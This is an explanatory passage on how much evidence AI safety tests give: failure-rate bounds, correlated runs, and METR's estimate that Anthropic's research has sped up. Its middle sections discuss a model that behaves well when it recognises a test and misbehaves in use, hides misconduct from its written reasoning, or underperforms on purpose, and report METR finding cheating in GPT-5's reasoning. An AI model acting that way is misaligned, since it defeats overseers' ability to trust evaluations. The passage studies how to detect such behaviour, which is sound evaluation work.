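If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. A model that fails at that rate would pass every trial 5% of the time, and a model that never fails would always do so, so the result favours the perfect model by 20 to 1. The result is much weaker evidence against lower failure rates. It favours a perfect model over one that fails once in 1,000 uses by only 2.7 to 1, and it barely distinguishes a perfect model from one that fails once in 100,000 uses. At that last rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about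 ten times a day. Reaching 10 to 1 against that rate would take about 230,000 trials without a failure.

Most evaluators can't write thousands of realistic scenarios, so they often run a small number many times. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 20 scenarios with 50 runs each. As with grouped benchmark questions, the bound then depends on ρ, which here is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The middle rows below assume that failure rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates.

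| Correlation between runs of one scenario | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 14% |

In the last row, the model either always fails in a given scenario or never does, so 50 runs give the evaluator no more information than one. A test with no failures can't show which row applies, because ρ can be estimated only from how failures cluster. The evaluator could use a value of ρ from earlier models that did fail, as Qiu did with coding benchmarks, though a new model may fail for different reasons. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count scenarios, not runs. All the figures assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use.

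### A model that recognises the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. But a model might misbehave in use and behave well whenever it detects a test. If it detects every test, it will show zero failures, just as a model that never misbehaves would. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations therefore stays at 1 however many trials the company runs.

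Imperfect detection makes the problem less absolute, but still serious. Suppose the model recognises a test with probability q and otherwise misbehaves at the rate r that it would show in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − q)r, and the bound on r becomes

r ≤ 3/(n(1 − q)).

If a model has no failures in 1,000 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests, its failure rate in use could be as high as 3%. If it recognises 99%, the rate could be as high as 30%, and if it recognises 99.9%, the trials put no upper limit on the rate.

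The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model recognises tests. They can estimate this by mixing records of tests with records of ordinary use and asking the model which are which. If it can't do better than chance, the second theory becomes much less plausible. A model that was hiding its behaviour might also hide this ability, so researchers could check whether a simple classifier can use the model's internal activations to tell tests from ordinary use. They could also build the tests from real requests, which would leave less for the model to recognise.

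The two theories disagree most directly about real use, where only one predicts failures. Checking samples of the model's work after release would test this, but only if the checkers can spot a failure that the model tries to conceal, and by then the failure may have done harm. Before release, researchers could try to change whether the model believes it is being tested by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. If the model then began to misbehave, that would be strong evidence for the theory that predicts failures in real use, provided that equally large random changes didn't have the same effect.

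Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The absence of deliberate underperformance is more informative because the same review found many cases of cheating, which shows that it could detect some kinds of misconduct. It would be less able to detect misconduct that the model kept out of its written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions from METR, which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

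Researchers could measure how much a clean review is worth by training models to misbehave only when they detect no monitoring, then giving them to reviewers who don't know which models they have. If the reviewers catch nine out of ten such models, a clean review of a new model favours good behaviour by about 10 to 1. If they catch only half, the ratio is 2 to 1. These figures apply to the new model only if its misbehaviour would be about as hard to find as the planted kind.

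### How METR judged the pace of research at Anthropic

METR faced many rival explanations at once when it estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team agreed on the estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

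The main public evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

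When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR made progress by looking for data that could distinguish between the explanations. Data from released models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are added. Brinsa says more cautiously that the new data points made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump. The internal records also let METR rule out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, which outsiders could not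 have done.

The remaining explanations for the acceleration were AI assistance, hiring and other changes inside the company. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

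METR gave little weight to evidence that was easy to collect but hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) likewise found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

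Cotra is more impressed by the polls. Progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' labour, so doubling the overall pace would require speeding up labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of ten, which "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's figure. But Cotra also says that substantially more or less is plausible, so the estimate would also have fit many other poll results.

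Output data don't settle the question either. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. Under Cotra's assumptions, a labour speed-up of 2 to 12 times would multiply the overall pace by about 1.2 to 2.6, before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. That range is almost as wide as METR's own range of 1.3 to 3.

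METR could still make its main claim, that progress has accelerated, because it holds anywhere in that range, whether progress is at 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The evidence is much weaker that Anthropic has passed the threshold in its own safety policy, which requires a doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

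Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR says. Anthropic could separate the effect of AI from that of hiring by withholding its models from randomly chosen research teams for a few months. Anthropic would lose some of those teams' output, and METR's experience with open-source developers suggests that many of the researchers would object.
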